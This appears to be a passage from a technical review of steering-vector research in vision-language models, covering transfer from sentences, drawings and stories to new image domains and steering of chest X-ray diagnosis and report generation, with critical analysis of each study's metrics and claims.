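The search for the best layer and strength used 500 to 600 questions of each CV-Bench type, and testing used a separate 150. With difference-of-means vectors, accuracy on spatial relations rose from 76.0% to 83.3% in the smaller PaliGemma 2, from 79.3% to 83.3% in the larger one and from 73.3% to 80.7% in Idefics3. Counting improved by at most 2.7 points, which is four questions out of 150. For the smaller PaliGemma 2, the best settings for spatial relations were layer 5 and a strength of 1.0, the lowest layer and highest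 strength searched, so there may be better settings outside that range.

With the layer and strength frozen, these are the accuracies on the five other datasets before and after steering with the difference of means, in per cent:

| Dataset | What the model has to do | PaliGemma 2 3B | PaliGemma 2 10B | Idefics3 8B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | Say how two household objects are arranged | 62.7 → 75.4 | 68.5 → 74.9 | 62.2 → 61.9 | 6.3 |
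| What'sUp-B | The same, with objects closer in size | 60.6 → 60.3 | 81.8 → 82.1 | 52.0 → 63.4 | 3.8 |
| BLINK | Judge bounding boxes around large objects | 41.2 → 44.3 | 51.6 → 57.7 | 53.6 → 55.7 | 3.8 |
| CLEVR | Count objects in rendered scenes | 52.4 → 67.1 | 70.7 → 80.4 | 59.8 → 94.0 | 19.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | Count objects in harder rendered scenes | 26.9 → 33.1 | 40.0 → 44.6 | 66.5 → 68.5 | 4.3 |

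The average gain from the difference of means is 7.6 points, compared with 6.0 for sparse autoencoder vectors, 3.9 for probe directions and 1.0 for the best prompt instruction the researchers found. Twelve of the 15 difference-of-means results show a gain of two points or more, and the other three are within 0.3 points of zero. A probe direction lowered accuracy by 3.1 points in one case.

Without CLEVR, the average drops to about 4.5 points. Idefics3's gain of 34.2 points on CLEVR is particularly odd, because the same kind of vector gained only 2.0 points on Super-CLEVR, where the model's unsteered accuracy was higher. The other two kinds of vector also gained more than 24 points for Idefics3 on CLEVR. Idefics3 may have a specific fault on CLEVR, such as a habit in how it answers, that many different vectors would correct. A random vector of the same length would be a good check on this,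 but the results compare steering with prompting instead.

There is also some evidence that the vectors are less specific than their names suggest. On CV-Bench, the vector for attributes such as colour improved the smaller PaliGemma 2's answers about spatial relations, and the vector for objects improved them less.

Gan and colleagues call the five datasets "out-of-distribution", meaning that they did not tune the layer or the strength on them. They did use a small labelled sample of each dataset to choose which tokens to steer. With a sample of 25 questions, a single answer changed the score by four percentage points, so the choice was probably noisy and may not have helped much. A more important limit is that household objects and rendered scenes are very different from scans or satellite images.

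Most gains on the new datasets were larger than those on CV-Bench. Gan and colleagues suggest that this is because What'sUp and CLEVR test almost only spatial relations and counting, while CV-Bench also requires skills that the vector does not improve. If so, the size of a gain depends on the questions as much as on how different the images are. Nobody tuned the settings on the new datasets for comparison, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated.

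Gan and colleagues published the work at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. The abstract repeats the 2025 abstract's headline gains of 7.3 points for spatial relations, 3.3 for counting and 34.2 for CLEVR. Both abstracts attribute the counting gain to the difference of means, but in the 2025 results it belongs to the sparse autoencoder vector. The new abstract leaves out the comparison with prompting and gives the CLEVR result as its example of generalisation, although that is by far the largest gain.

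### From drawn shapes to photographs

Savietto and colleagues tested a clearer shift, from drawings to photographs. They built vectors for six colours from drawings of plain shapes and tested them on 60 photographs, ten for each colour. For each photograph, they steered the model towards each of the other five colours, for a total of 300 interventions per model, and asked it what colour the object was. An intervention succeeded if the model named the target colour.

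They did this by swapping one colour for another. If A is the old colour and B the new one, and both vectors have length 1, each image token changes as follows:

h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B

The number h·v_A measures how far the activation points along the old colour. If it is 3 for a token that covers part of a red rose, the formula removes 3 units of red and adds 3 units of blue. For a token that covers the grey wall behind the rose, h·v_A might be 0.1, so the token barely changes. If photographs produce larger activations than drawings, the swap grows in proportion, so there is no need to search for a new α.

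The success rates, in per cent, depended heavily on how the researchers obtained the vectors:

| Vector | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class average (centroid) | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |
| Plain probe direction | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| Probe direction after regularisation | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 |

The centroid vectors transferred well from drawings to photographs, even though the drawings had a single shade of each colour and the photographs had many, along with shadows and highlights. Subtracting the average over all activations should remove much of what the drawings have in common, including their flat look.

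The plain probes' failure is more surprising, since a probe can be an excellent classifier. But a classifier has to ignore whatever else varies in the data, and it may do so by subtracting one number from another. Suppose activations have two dimensions, redness adds (1, 0), and lighting adds some multiple of (1, 1). The first number alone is a poor guide to redness because lighting changes it too, but the first number minus the second is exactly the redness. The perfect classifier therefore has the weights (1, −1), even though redness adds (1, 0).

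As a steering vector, (1, −1) is much worse because it lowers the second number, which redness does not affect. If the swap formula removes this direction from an activation of (1, 0), the result is (0.5, 0.5), so half of the redness remains and the rest of the change looks like lighting. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a classifier has far more ways to use such differences, and its direction can be almost perpendicular to the change that redness makes. The class average avoids this problem, since lighting averages out over many images if it is unrelated to colour. The regularisation keeps only the main directions of variation among the probe vectors, which removes some of the unhelpful components. This was enough for InternVL2.5 but not for the other two models.

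Savietto and colleagues trained the probes on drawings with several shapes but computed the centroids from drawings with only one, so the difference in images may explain part of the probes' disadvantage.

Colour is also one of the simplest visual concepts. When the researchers steered combinations such as "red square" to "blue triangle", the centroid vectors succeeded in 78.1% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL, 35.9% for InternVL2.5 and 75.3% for Gemma 3. These tests used drawings, so the image domain had not changed, but the standard was stricter because the model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and leave its report of a third unchanged. Even so, moving to a harder concept seems to have reduced success more than moving from drawings to photographs did. Success on the photographs also meant making the model give a wrong answer. This shows that the vector controls what the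 model reports about colour, but a vector that makes answers more accurate has to act differently on each image, depending on its content.

### Emotion vectors across datasets, stories and models

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares vectors for the same six emotions built from seven sources. Two sources are collections of real faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), one is a set of generated portraits, one is a set of generated scenes that evoke an emotion, and three are sets of stories by different language models. The researchers built each vector by subtracting the average over all six emotions from the average for one, then removing the main directions in which emotionally neutral examples vary. They did this for Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, each with about 8 billion parameters.

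Vectors for the same emotion were similar across image sources, but far from identical. Their average cosine similarity was 0.55 to 0.65 between AffectNet and RAF-DB, depending on the model, and 0.55 to 0.68 between AffectNet and the generated portraits, so synthetic faces were about as close to AffectNet as another set of real faces. The similarity was only 0.30 to 0.44 between AffectNet and the generated scenes. The subject of an image therefore seems to matter more than whether it is a photograph. AffectNet and both generated sources had 3,000 images per emotion, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

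The same label can mean different things in two datasets. Xing and colleagues ranked held-out images from AffectNet and RAF-DB, two face datasets, by their similarity to each dataset's own disgust vector. In Qwen3-VL, 80% of the top 50 AffectNet images were labelled "disgust", compared with 8% for RAF-DB, where nearly all the rest were happy or neutral faces. The RAF-DB disgust vector also lay closer to happiness, while the AffectNet one lay closer to anger. The interaction between concept and domain that weakens transfer can therefore occur even between two collections of faces. Classifiers built from RAF-DB still sorted AffectNet images into the six emotions with 38% to 42% accuracy, where chance is 16.7%. AffectNet's own vectors reached 51.4% in Qwen3-VL.

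These comparisons between image datasets involve geometry and classification. Xing and colleagues tested steering within each dataset, applying each image vector to held-out faces from the dataset it came from. They added the vector to all image tokens, at half the average length of an activation at that layer, and asked the model how the person felt. In Qwen3-VL, AffectNet vectors raised the log-probability of the matching emotion word by 4.96 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 140, and lowered that of the other five by 1.43. Random vectors of the same length changed the log-probability of the matching word by 0.19 and of the others by 0.24. The AffectNet vectors had smaller effects in the other models, 2.19 in InternVL3.5 and 1.29 in Ministral-3, but random vectors again had very little effect.

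The one transfer they tested by steering was from stories to faces. The story vectors had cosines of only 0.19 to 0.25 with the image vectors, yet worked about as well. In Qwen3-VL, they raised the matching word by 4.77 on AffectNet and by 6.07 on RAF-DB, compared with 5.34 for the image vectors on RAF-DB. Across the three models and two face datasets, the story vectors had 0.86 to 1.28 times the effect of the image vectors. These are effectively high transfer ratios, obtained without retuning the layer or strength.

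It is less clear whether the vectors change what the model identifies in the face. Xing and colleagues also asked Qwen3-VL how the assistant felt, and how someone not in the picture felt. The vectors still pushed the model towards the matching emotion word, about 70% as strongly as for the person in the picture. Much of the effect may therefore be a general push towards certain words, which would also explain why vectors derived from stories work so well. However, steering did not affect all answers equally. It changed the model's answer about the person's emotion on 47% of images, but its answer about gender on only 2%.

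Steering can change an answer's log-probability without changing which answer the model gives. Steering towards disgust made "disgust" the model's answer on fewer than 1% of 3,500 AffectNet images, while steering towards the other five emotions succeeded on 14% to 60%. For the main steering tests, the researchers chose only images that the unsteered model had classified correctly, and they did not test whether steering can correct mistakes.

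Moving a vector to another model requires an extra step, because the models use different coordinates. When Xing and colleagues added Ministral-3's AffectNet vectors directly to Qwen3-VL, the matching word rose by only 0.04. They then ran the same 3,000 images through both models and found the rotation R that brings the two sets of activations, X and X′, as close together as possible:

R = argmin ‖XR − X′‖, where R may rotate or reflect but not stretch

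With neutral faces as the shared images, the rotated vectors raised the matching word's score by 4.11, or 83% of the effect of Qwen3-VL's own vectors. With ordinary ImageNet images, the increase was 3.33, or 67%. A rotation found on general web images therefore preserved most of the effect on faces, though images closer to the target worked better.

Averaging over sources may help too. The researchers rotated the vectors of all three models into shared coordinates and averaged them over the seven sources. In Qwen3-VL, the averaged vectors had an effect of 5.60 on AffectNet faces, compared with 4.96 for vectors from AffectNet alone. AffectNet was one of the seven sources, so this does not test transfer to an unseen domain, but it does suggest that robust vectors should be built from several kinds of image rather than one.

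Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, found similar transfer in models that generate images as well as text. They built vectors for eight concepts from 100 pairs of sentences or of generated images, and had another AI model judge whether the steered output showed more of the concept. Their measure, "recovery", is again a transfer ratio, with the judge's verdicts averaged over a range of strengths. In UniAR, one of three models, text vectors recovered 84% of the effect of image vectors on images, and image vectors recovered 74% of the effect of text vectors on text. In the other two models, text vectors often did better on images than image vectors did, with average recoveries of 110% and 120%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to weak image vectors, which inflate the ratio by making its denominator small.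 The transferred vectors also needed higher strengths, and each kind of vector had its own range, so achieving these recoveries depends on finding the right strength in the new setting.

Transfer varied widely by concept. Emotion transferred best between text and images, with an average recovery of 0.95 in both directions. Object size transferred well from text to images but poorly from images to text (0.32), and left versus right failed in most settings. The left-right failures are consistent with the gains Gan and colleagues found on spatial questions. Their vector represents spatial relations in general and may simply strengthen the model's use of spatial information, whereas a vector for "left" has to move an object to a particular side.

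### Sources, targets and results

The table lists the main transfer tests and the settings researchers tuned for the target. Percentages for the emotion vectors and UniAR compare the transferred vector with one from the target's own kind of data.

| Experiment | Source of the vector | Target images | Retuned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTI (Liu and colleagues) | 50 captioned images from one dataset | MSCOCO photographs | Strengths, by grid search | Captions with an invented object: 51.0% → 35.8% in LLaVA-1.5 |
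| Gan and colleagues, spatial relations | Sentences; layer and strength from CV-Bench | What'sUp and BLINK | Which tokens to steer | Average gains of 3.8 to 6.3 points |
| Gan and colleagues, counting | Sentences; layer and strength from CV-Bench | CLEVR and Super-CLEVR renders | Which tokens to steer | Average gains of 19.6 and 4.3 points |
| Savietto and colleagues, centroids | Drawings of single shapes | 60 photographs | Nothing | 84.7% to 95.7% success |
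| Savietto and colleagues, plain probes | Drawings of several shapes | 60 photographs | Nothing | 3.7%, 61.1% and 3.7% success |
| Xing and colleagues, steering | Stories | Real faces | Nothing | 86% to 128% of the image vectors' effect |
| Xing and colleagues, classification only | RAF-DB faces | AffectNet faces | Not applicable | 38% to 42% accuracy; chance is 16.7% |
| Zeng and colleagues, UniAR | Sentences | Images that the model generates | Range of strengths | 84% of the image vectors' effect |

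## Do steering vectors work on medical scans?

No published experiment seems to have applied a steering vector built on photographs, unchanged, to medical scans. The main steering studies in medicine build their vectors from chest X-rays or X-ray reports and test them on other chest X-rays, so they can show whether steering works within radiology and whether it carries over from one hospital's X-rays to another's. Steering clearly changes these models' outputs, but the evidence that it makes them more accurate is weaker than the headline results suggest.

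### Steering a yes/no diagnosis

The simplest case is asking a model whether a patient has pneumonia, given a chest X-ray. Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) steered three medical models on this question in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*. They built one vector from the difference in mean activations between 30 X-rays with pneumonia and 30 normal ones, asking the same question each time. They built a second from sentences about pneumonia and, as a control, a third from affirmative and negative phrasing, which should push the model towards "yes" whatever the X-ray shows.

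The test set was a public collection of children's X-rays, 390 with pneumonia and 234 without. The main measure was the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of pneumonia cases the model detects, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases.

With a fixed cut-off of 0.5 between "yes" and "no", steering MedGemma with the vector from X-rays raised its F1 from 0.576 to 0.859, but the control vector raised it to 0.873. MedGemma had apparently ranked the X-rays well but answered "no" too often, so any push towards "yes" helped. When Farina and colleagues chose a better cut-off using 100 separate images, the unsteered model scored 0.891, and none of the three vectors reliably improved on that. The results were similar for CheXOne, a model trained specifically on chest X-rays. With a cut-off chosen the same way, no vector reliably improved it, and at the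 fixed cut-off, random vectors of the same length often did about as well as the chosen ones.

The third model, NV-Reason-CXR, did improve with a well-chosen cut-off, from 0.769 to 0.873 with the vector from X-rays. However, a model would also score 0.769 by diagnosing pneumonia in every child, since 780 of the 1,014 children had it. Before steering, NV-Reason-CXR also gave very little probability to "yes" or "no" as its first word, so the vector may have worked partly by getting the model to answer in the required form. Farina and colleagues think that this and better separation of sick from healthy children both contributed.

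All of these are in-domain vectors, built and tested on the same collection. If a vector built from photographs had produced MedGemma's first result, it would have looked like excellent transfer, even though a vector for "yes" had the same effect.

### Editing features while a model writes a report

Radiologists mostly need written reports rather than yes/no answers. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) steered three report-writing models: RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. They used MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports.

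The researchers first recorded a model's activations while it wrote reports on 3,000 X-rays from the training data, and trained a sparse autoencoder at each of several layers. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which at most 64 are active on any one token. To find which features cause errors, they ranked the reports by number of errors and kept the roughly 500 features per layer whose average activation differed most between the worst quarter and the best. A feature that is more active in bad reports need not cause the errors, so they also set each candidate to zero, one at a time, and had the model rewrite 100 held-out reports. They marked a feature for suppression if errors fell without it, and for boosting if errors rose.

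While the model writes a new report, the method removes the suppressed features and doubles the boosted ones at four layers. In the notation used for sparse autoencoders earlier, where feature j has direction dⱼ and amount aⱼ, the edit is

h′ = h + α (Σ aⱼdⱼ over boosted features − Σ aⱼdⱼ over suppressed features)

The amounts aⱼ depend on the token, so this isn't a steering vector in the strict sense. If none of the listed features is active, nothing changes. The directions and lists are fixed, but making them requires data from the target domain, in this case X-rays with reference reports. The researchers also chose the strength α and the number of features separately for each model, using 200 validation X-rays. For RadVLM, the whole preparation took about 27 GPU-hours, compared with about 350 for improving the same model by reinforcement learning.

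Some of the features on these lists may be there by chance. At layer 16, zeroing the strongest suppress feature for missed findings reduced them by 0.09 per report, and a few of the 500 candidates could easily reach that figure by luck. The strongest boost features had larger effects. Zeroing one that is most active where a report lists old rib fractures and implanted devices added 0.37 missed findings per report.

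The edits improved all three models on 3,314 test X-rays, as measured by a composite of four automatic scores that compare a generated report with the radiologist's. The composite rose by 5.4% for RadVLM (from 31.5 to 33.2), 7.2% for LLaVA-Rad and 17.0% for CheXOne (from 25.0 to 29.2). The CheXOne figure doesn't match its four published component scores, which give 26.6 before steering and 29.2 after when combined using the published weights, a rise of about 10%. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the gains as moderate compared with those from retraining, and leave comparisons with other steering methods to future work.

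### Fewer missed findings, more false ones

The composite score hides a trade-off. GREEN, which has the largest weight in it, uses a language model to match the findings in the two reports and count the clinically significant errors. For RadVLM, these were the counts before and after steering on MIMIC-CXR and on IU-Xray, a separate collection from Indiana University:

| Type of error | MIMIC-CXR | IU-Xray |
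|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 → 6,417 | 2,140 → 2,363 |
| Missed finding | 7,888 → 7,234 | 6,498 → 5,648 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 → 1,208 | 203 → 279 |
| Wrong severity | 881 → 953 | 310 → 245 |
| False or missing comparison with earlier scans | 265 → 202 | 414 → 317 |
| Total | 15,379 → 16,014 | 9,565 → 8,852 |

Steering RadVLM on MIMIC-CXR reduced missed findings by 654 but increased hallucinated findings by 1,112. Total errors rose by 635, yet the average GREEN score improved from 27.7% to 28.8%.

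The formula explains how. If M is the number of matched findings in a report and E the number of errors, then

GREEN = M / (M + E)

Suppose a report has three matched findings and five errors, some of them omissions. Its score is 3/8, or 0.375. If steering recovers one missed finding, M rises to 4 and E falls to 4, for a score of 4/8. If it also adds two false findings, the score is 4/10. That is still higher than at the start, although the report now has six errors instead of five. A recovered finding counts twice, as one more match and one less error, and leaves the denominator unchanged. A false finding only increases the denominator. (Nooralahzadeh and colleagues write that a recovered finding also reduces the denominator, which their own formula contradicts, but their conclusion still holds.)

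More generally, recovering r findings and adding f new errors raises the score whenever

r / f > M / (M + E)

The right-hand side is the score before steering. If a report starts at 0.277, RadVLM's average, its score still rises when steering adds three false findings for every one it recovers. RadVLM gained about two new errors of other kinds for each missed finding it avoided, which is well within that limit, although totals can only approximate the published score because it is an average over reports. The worse a report is before steering, the more false findings it can gain per recovered finding and still score higher.

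Nooralahzadeh and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a missed pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) can do more harm than an unnecessary remark about a normal variation in the heart's outline. They attribute the extra false findings mostly to longer, more complete reports with some stock phrases, and they point out that other scores improved alongside GREEN. But they also note that two of those scores, RadGraph and RadCliQ, reward recovered findings as GREEN does, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The counts above already exclude errors classed as insignificant under GREEN. In one of the paper's own examples, the unsteered report on a normal chest X-ray was entirely correct, and steering added false findings of fluid around the lung and a partial lung collapse, which are hard to dismiss as harmless stock phrases.

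Whether fewer missed findings justify more false ones depends on how a hospital uses the reports. A radiologist who checks every draft can delete a false finding more easily than notice an omission. If the hospital uses the reports to decide which patients get further tests, 1,112 extra false findings in 3,314 reports could lead to many unnecessary scans. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that users who need fewer false findings lower α, tuning it on their own validation data. That may help, but the features often involve the same trade-off. At layer 16, zeroing 80 of the 500 candidate features reduced false findings but increased missed ones.

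### The same edits at another hospital

For IU-Xray, the researchers reused the autoencoders, feature lists and strength from MIMIC-CXR without changes. Across 3,307 X-rays, missed findings fell by 850, false findings rose by 223, and total errors fell by 713. GREEN rose from 49.7% to 53.6%, and the composite score rose by 5.4%, as it did on MIMIC-CXR. One component of the composite, CheXbert, which checks for 14 standard labels such as pneumonia and fracture, fell from 49.2 to 47.0.

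This is good evidence that the edits carry over between similar datasets. Nobody built a set of edits on IU-Xray for comparison, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio, but the edits did less damage there than on the collection they came from. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to IU-Xray's shorter reports. The unsteered model's balance of errors probably matters too. On IU-Xray, unsteered RadVLM missed three findings for every one it invented, compared with one and a half on MIMIC-CXR. An edit that makes the model report more helps more where omissions are the main problem. In a hospital where the model already reported too much, the same edit could do net harm even if the features worked the same way.

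The researchers conclude that the features belong to the model rather than to MIMIC-CXR. Feature numbers don't correspond between models, so feature 1925 in one is not the counterpart of feature 1925 in another, and the researchers compared the three models by their features' effects. For each model, they took the 100 strongest boost features at each layer and worked out which of the four main error types each one affected most. The profiles for boost features overlapped by 65% to 75% between models, while those for suppress features overlapped by only 41% to 58%.

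The contexts in which the features are active suggest a reason. Boost features tend to respond to habits of careful reporting, such as stating that something is absent or going through lungs, heart and bones in order. Any model trained on chest X-ray reports is likely to learn these habits. Suppress features tend to respond to stock phrases that a model finishes once it has started them, whatever the image shows. These phrases differ between models, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues recommend finding the features to suppress separately for each model.

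However, this comparison is fairly coarse. It shows that boost features in different models affect the same types of error, but not that they do the same thing, and the researchers did not move any features from one model to another. For RadVLM and CheXOne, the confidence intervals for boost and suppress features also overlap (0.56 to 0.94 and 0.45 to 0.71), although the researchers write that the intervals are separate for every pair.

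### Removing invented comparisons with earlier scans

Radiologists usually compare an X-ray with the patient's previous ones, so their reports often include phrases such as "no interval change". More than 76% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR's training data refer to an earlier examination. Models trained on these reports write the same phrases even when they have no earlier image to compare. This may delay treatment if the report wrongly describes a condition as stable, or lead to an unnecessary procedure if it wrongly describes it as worsening.

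In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these comparisons with a steering vector. They paired original reports with versions that had the comparisons edited out, ran the model on the same X-ray with each version, and took the difference between the activations at the last token. Averaging these differences works badly because comparison wording tends to appear with particular findings. "Unchanged" often describes a chronic condition, and "increased" often describes fluid in or around the lungs. The average therefore contains some of the model's direction for those findings. With a vector based on this average, the model BiomedGPT made almost as many comparisons as before, while its macro-F1 (the average F1 over 14 clinical labels) fell from 0.224 to 0.172.

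To separate style from findings, Li and colleagues had a language model split the reports into individual findings and sort them into classes such as improved, worsened, unchanged and device-related. They computed the main direction of the differences within each class, p₁, …, p_C. A procedure called QR decomposition then made these directions perpendicular: it keeps the first, and removes from each later one whatever lies along those before it. The steering vector is the average of the results q₁, …, q_C, scaled to length 1:

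v = Σ q_c / ‖Σ q_c‖

The reasoning is that the style of a comparison is common to every class while the clinical content varies, so averaging should keep the style and dilute the rest. That is a good argument for averaging over classes, but not for the QR step. QR makes the class directions perpendicular to one another, not to the clinical findings. It also removes part of what the classes have in common, which is what the vector is meant to capture. Suppose each class direction is p_c = s + u_c, where s is the shared style and u_c is the content specific to that class, and that s and all the u_c have equal length and are perpendicular to each other. With four classes, the plain average has a cosine of 0.89 with s. After QR, this falls to 0.81. Real activations are messier, but the improvement over the first vector may well come from sorting the findings rather than from making the directions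 perpendicular. Testing a vector from the plain average over classes would settle this, but the researchers do not report one.

The steering rule differs slightly from the usual one:

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h/‖h‖ + λv) / ‖h/‖h‖ + λv‖

λ is the steering strength, which is negative because the aim is to remove something. The rule turns the activation away from v without changing its length, so larger activations change more, as in the colour swaps.

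These are the main BiomedGPT results before and after steering, on 1,000 test cases from each collection. FilBERT is a classifier that estimates how likely a report is to refer to earlier scans. The cue-word figure is the share of the text made up of expressions such as "stable" and "compared to".

| Test set | Place and strength | FilBERT | Cue words | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Attention outputs, −0.3 | 0.237 → 0.189 | 0.81% → 0.79% | 0.224 → 0.321 |
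| CheXpert Plus | Attention outputs, −0.5 | 0.223 → 0.153 | 15.8% → 17.2% | 0.303 → 0.323 |
| IU-Xray | All decoder layers, −0.1 | 0.198 → 0.124 | 16.6% → 12.0% | 0.412 → 0.416 |

On MIMIC-CXR, FilBERT's estimate fell by a fifth, and a separate count of sentences with invented comparisons fell from 0.22 to 0.16 per report. Macro-F1 rose by 0.097, which Li and colleagues take as proof that removing comparisons need not reduce clinical accuracy. But one variant, which inserts the vector as an extra token and has a listed strength of zero, also scored 0.071 higher than the baseline on macro-F1, even though FilBERT's estimate and the cue-word count were unchanged to four decimal places. If that variant's reports did not change, their clinical accuracy cannot have improved, so much of the 0.097 gain may come from the F1 calculation rather than from steering.

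### How "zero-shot" was the transfer?

Li and colleagues describe the tests on CheXpert Plus and IU-Xray as zero-shot transfer, meaning that the vector came entirely from MIMIC-CXR. The main reductions they report in FilBERT's estimate are 31.3% and 37.3%, larger than on MIMIC-CXR. But they give two accounts of where the vector came from. In the results section, they say they derived it only from MIMIC-CXR's training set. In the methods section, they say they found the report pairs in several collections, including CheXpert Plus and IU-Xray. If the second account is right, they built the vector partly from the test collections, and the results are not evidence of transfer.

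The settings also changed between collections. The table shows a different steering strength for each one, and a different place to steer for IU-Xray. Li and colleagues report the best setting for each collection, so even if the vector came only from MIMIC-CXR, the settings were still specific to each collection. A hospital without test data could not have known which setting to use.

The transfer results are also more consistent on IU-Xray than on CheXpert Plus. On IU-Xray, FilBERT's estimate and the cue words both fell, and sentences with invented comparisons fell by about 40%. On CheXpert Plus, FilBERT's estimate fell by almost a third, but cue words became more common and the number of those sentences fell by only 2%. The researchers count a setting as an improvement only if it reduces cue words without lowering macro-F1, so this one does not qualify. Steering all decoder layers at −0.2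 does qualify, and lowers FilBERT's estimate by 27%. There is therefore reasonable evidence that a vector against invented comparisons works on several chest X-ray collections, and weaker evidence that it works on a new one without adjustment.

Results also varied between models. The vector had almost no effect on LLaVA-Med, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model's design. BiomedGPT uses cross-attention, so its decoder layers look up the image features directly as it generates text. LLaVA-Med, like most of the models described so far, instead places image tokens before the text. The researchers suggest that this spreads the tendency to invent comparisons through the whole network, so a single direction can't capture it.

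If true, this would count against steering in most current models, but the evidence for it is weak. Unsteered LLaVA-Med produced no cue words on MIMIC-CXR, so there was hardly anything to remove. The study's third model does have cross-attention, yet the vector slightly increased FilBERT's estimate and lowered macro-F1. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed the reports of RadVLM and LLaVA-Rad, which belong to the same design families as Qwen3-VL and LLaVA. Their method and target were different, but their results show that such models respond to changes in their activations.

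### How general-purpose fixes fare on medical questions

There is no direct test of a steering vector built from photographs on medical scans, so the closest evidence is how other methods for reducing hallucination perform when they move from everyday images to medical ones. *MedHEval* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such methods, none of which is a steering vector. Most are decoding methods, which change how the model chooses each word and leave its activations alone. For example, VCD compares the word probabilities for the real image with those for a noisy copy, DoLa compares predictions from different layers, and OPERA adds a penalty during the search for the best sentence. PAI instead increases the model's attention to image tokens.

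For two versions of LLaVA-Med, the best of the seven remedies improved accuracy on questions about chest X-rays by 3.4 and 5.8 percentage points. On a mixture of X-rays, CT and MRI, the best gains were only 0.8 and 1.5 points. Without any remedy, the models answered about half of the mixed questions correctly, compared with almost 70% of the chest X-ray questions. The same remedy in the same model can therefore improve accuracy about four times as much on one kind of medical image as on another.

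One possible reason is that the model represents the scan poorly to begin with. *Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation* (2025) argues that existing remedies overlook the quality of the visual representations medical models learn, using abdominal CT scans as an example. A fixed steering vector can change how the model uses the information in its activations, but it can't add information about a fracture or tumour that the encoder missed.

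When the LLaVA-Med models wrote whole reports, some remedies reduced one kind of error but increased the other. In the newer version, M3ID, which is meant to make the output depend more on the image, lowered the share of reported findings that were false from 19.7% to 18.2%. But the share of real findings that the model reported also fell, from 13.3% to 10.7%. RadVLM showed the opposite trade-off. In the older version of LLaVA-Med, OPERA and DAMRO improved both measures. On questions that combined an X-ray with the patient's history, all seven methods lowered the older version's accuracy.

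*VGS-Decoding* (Kolli, Dukre and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for the same remedies. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about X-rays, CT and MRI, VCD, DoLa and OPERA each lowered LLaVA-Med's overall score from 53.6 to between 47.3 and 49.1. All three also lowered the score of CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, but DoLa raised MedGemma's from 56.3 to 63.4. The LLaVA-Med results partly contradict Chang and colleagues, who found that DoLa and OPERA slightly helped that model on questions drawn partly from the same VQA-RAD images. The two studies wrote or chose their questions differently and scored the answers differently, which apparently was enough to produce a small gain in one and a loss of several points in the other.

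The alternative that Kolli and colleagues propose is also a decoding method. It runs the model on the scan and on a noisy copy, and compares the probability of each possible next word, P with the scan and P′ with the copy:

VGS = (P − P′) / (P + P′)

A word that depends on the scan should become less likely when noise hides the details, so its score is positive. A word the model would have written anyway scores about zero or below. The method then multiplies P by 1 + VGS (with a small minimum to avoid zero) and rescales the probabilities. If "left" has a probability of 0.6 with the scan and 0.2 with the noisy copy, its score is 0.5 and its weight rises by half. If "right" goes from 0.3 to 0.5, its score is −0.25 and its weight falls by a quarter.

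This improved the overall score for all three models on both test sets, by between 0.1 and 9.1 points, but it takes about twice as long as ordinary decoding. It is relevant here mainly because it uses no direction learned from photographs. For every scan and every word, it makes a new measurement of what is fixed in advance in a steering vector.

### From chest X-rays to CT, MRI, pathology and photographs

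Moving from MIMIC-CXR to IU-Xray changes the hospital, patients, equipment and report length, but almost nothing else. Both collections pair frontal greyscale images of the same organs with English reports that use the same vocabulary for the same few dozen findings. The shared report style may explain much of the transfer, since several of the features that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues boosted respond to the conventions of chest X-ray reports.

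Other medical images lack much of what chest X-rays share. A CT examination can consist of hundreds of cross-sections, and a small tumour may appear in only a few. In MRI, fluid is bright or dark depending on the scanner settings. Pathology slides are coloured images of stained tissue under a microscope, and their reports describe cells and glands. A feature that makes a model mention the bones after the lungs has no obvious use for these reports. The activation change that accompanies hallucination may also depend on the kind of image, for example differing between photographs and scans, and tests on two collections of chest X-rays can't show whether it does. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues call anything beyond chest X-rays an open question.

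The evidence is even weaker for vectors derived from photographs, because every vector or feature list in these studies came from medical data. Even with medical data, the clearest effects were on how readily a model answers "yes" or how much it includes in a report. A vector derived from photographs to reduce invented objects might lead to fewer false findings on scans but more missed ones, the opposite of the effect on RadVLM.

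## Do steering vectors work for driving and robot navigation?

Steering vectors can change what a small driving model reports about a street, and a vector built in simulation seems to have helped a real robot navigate with an unfamiliar camera. The navigation result goes beyond the medical evidence because the same vector was used on a different kind of image. However, that vector makes the model reason more often and does not target what it identifies in the image. The main driving tests use simulated streets at close range, and no published experiment seems to have applied a vector built from everyday photographs to road scenes.

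### Steering what a driving model reports

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) studied five vision-language models, one of them in two versions. All have fewer than 4 billion parameters, because vehicle computers can't run much larger models. DriveFusionQA is the only one fine-tuned for driving.

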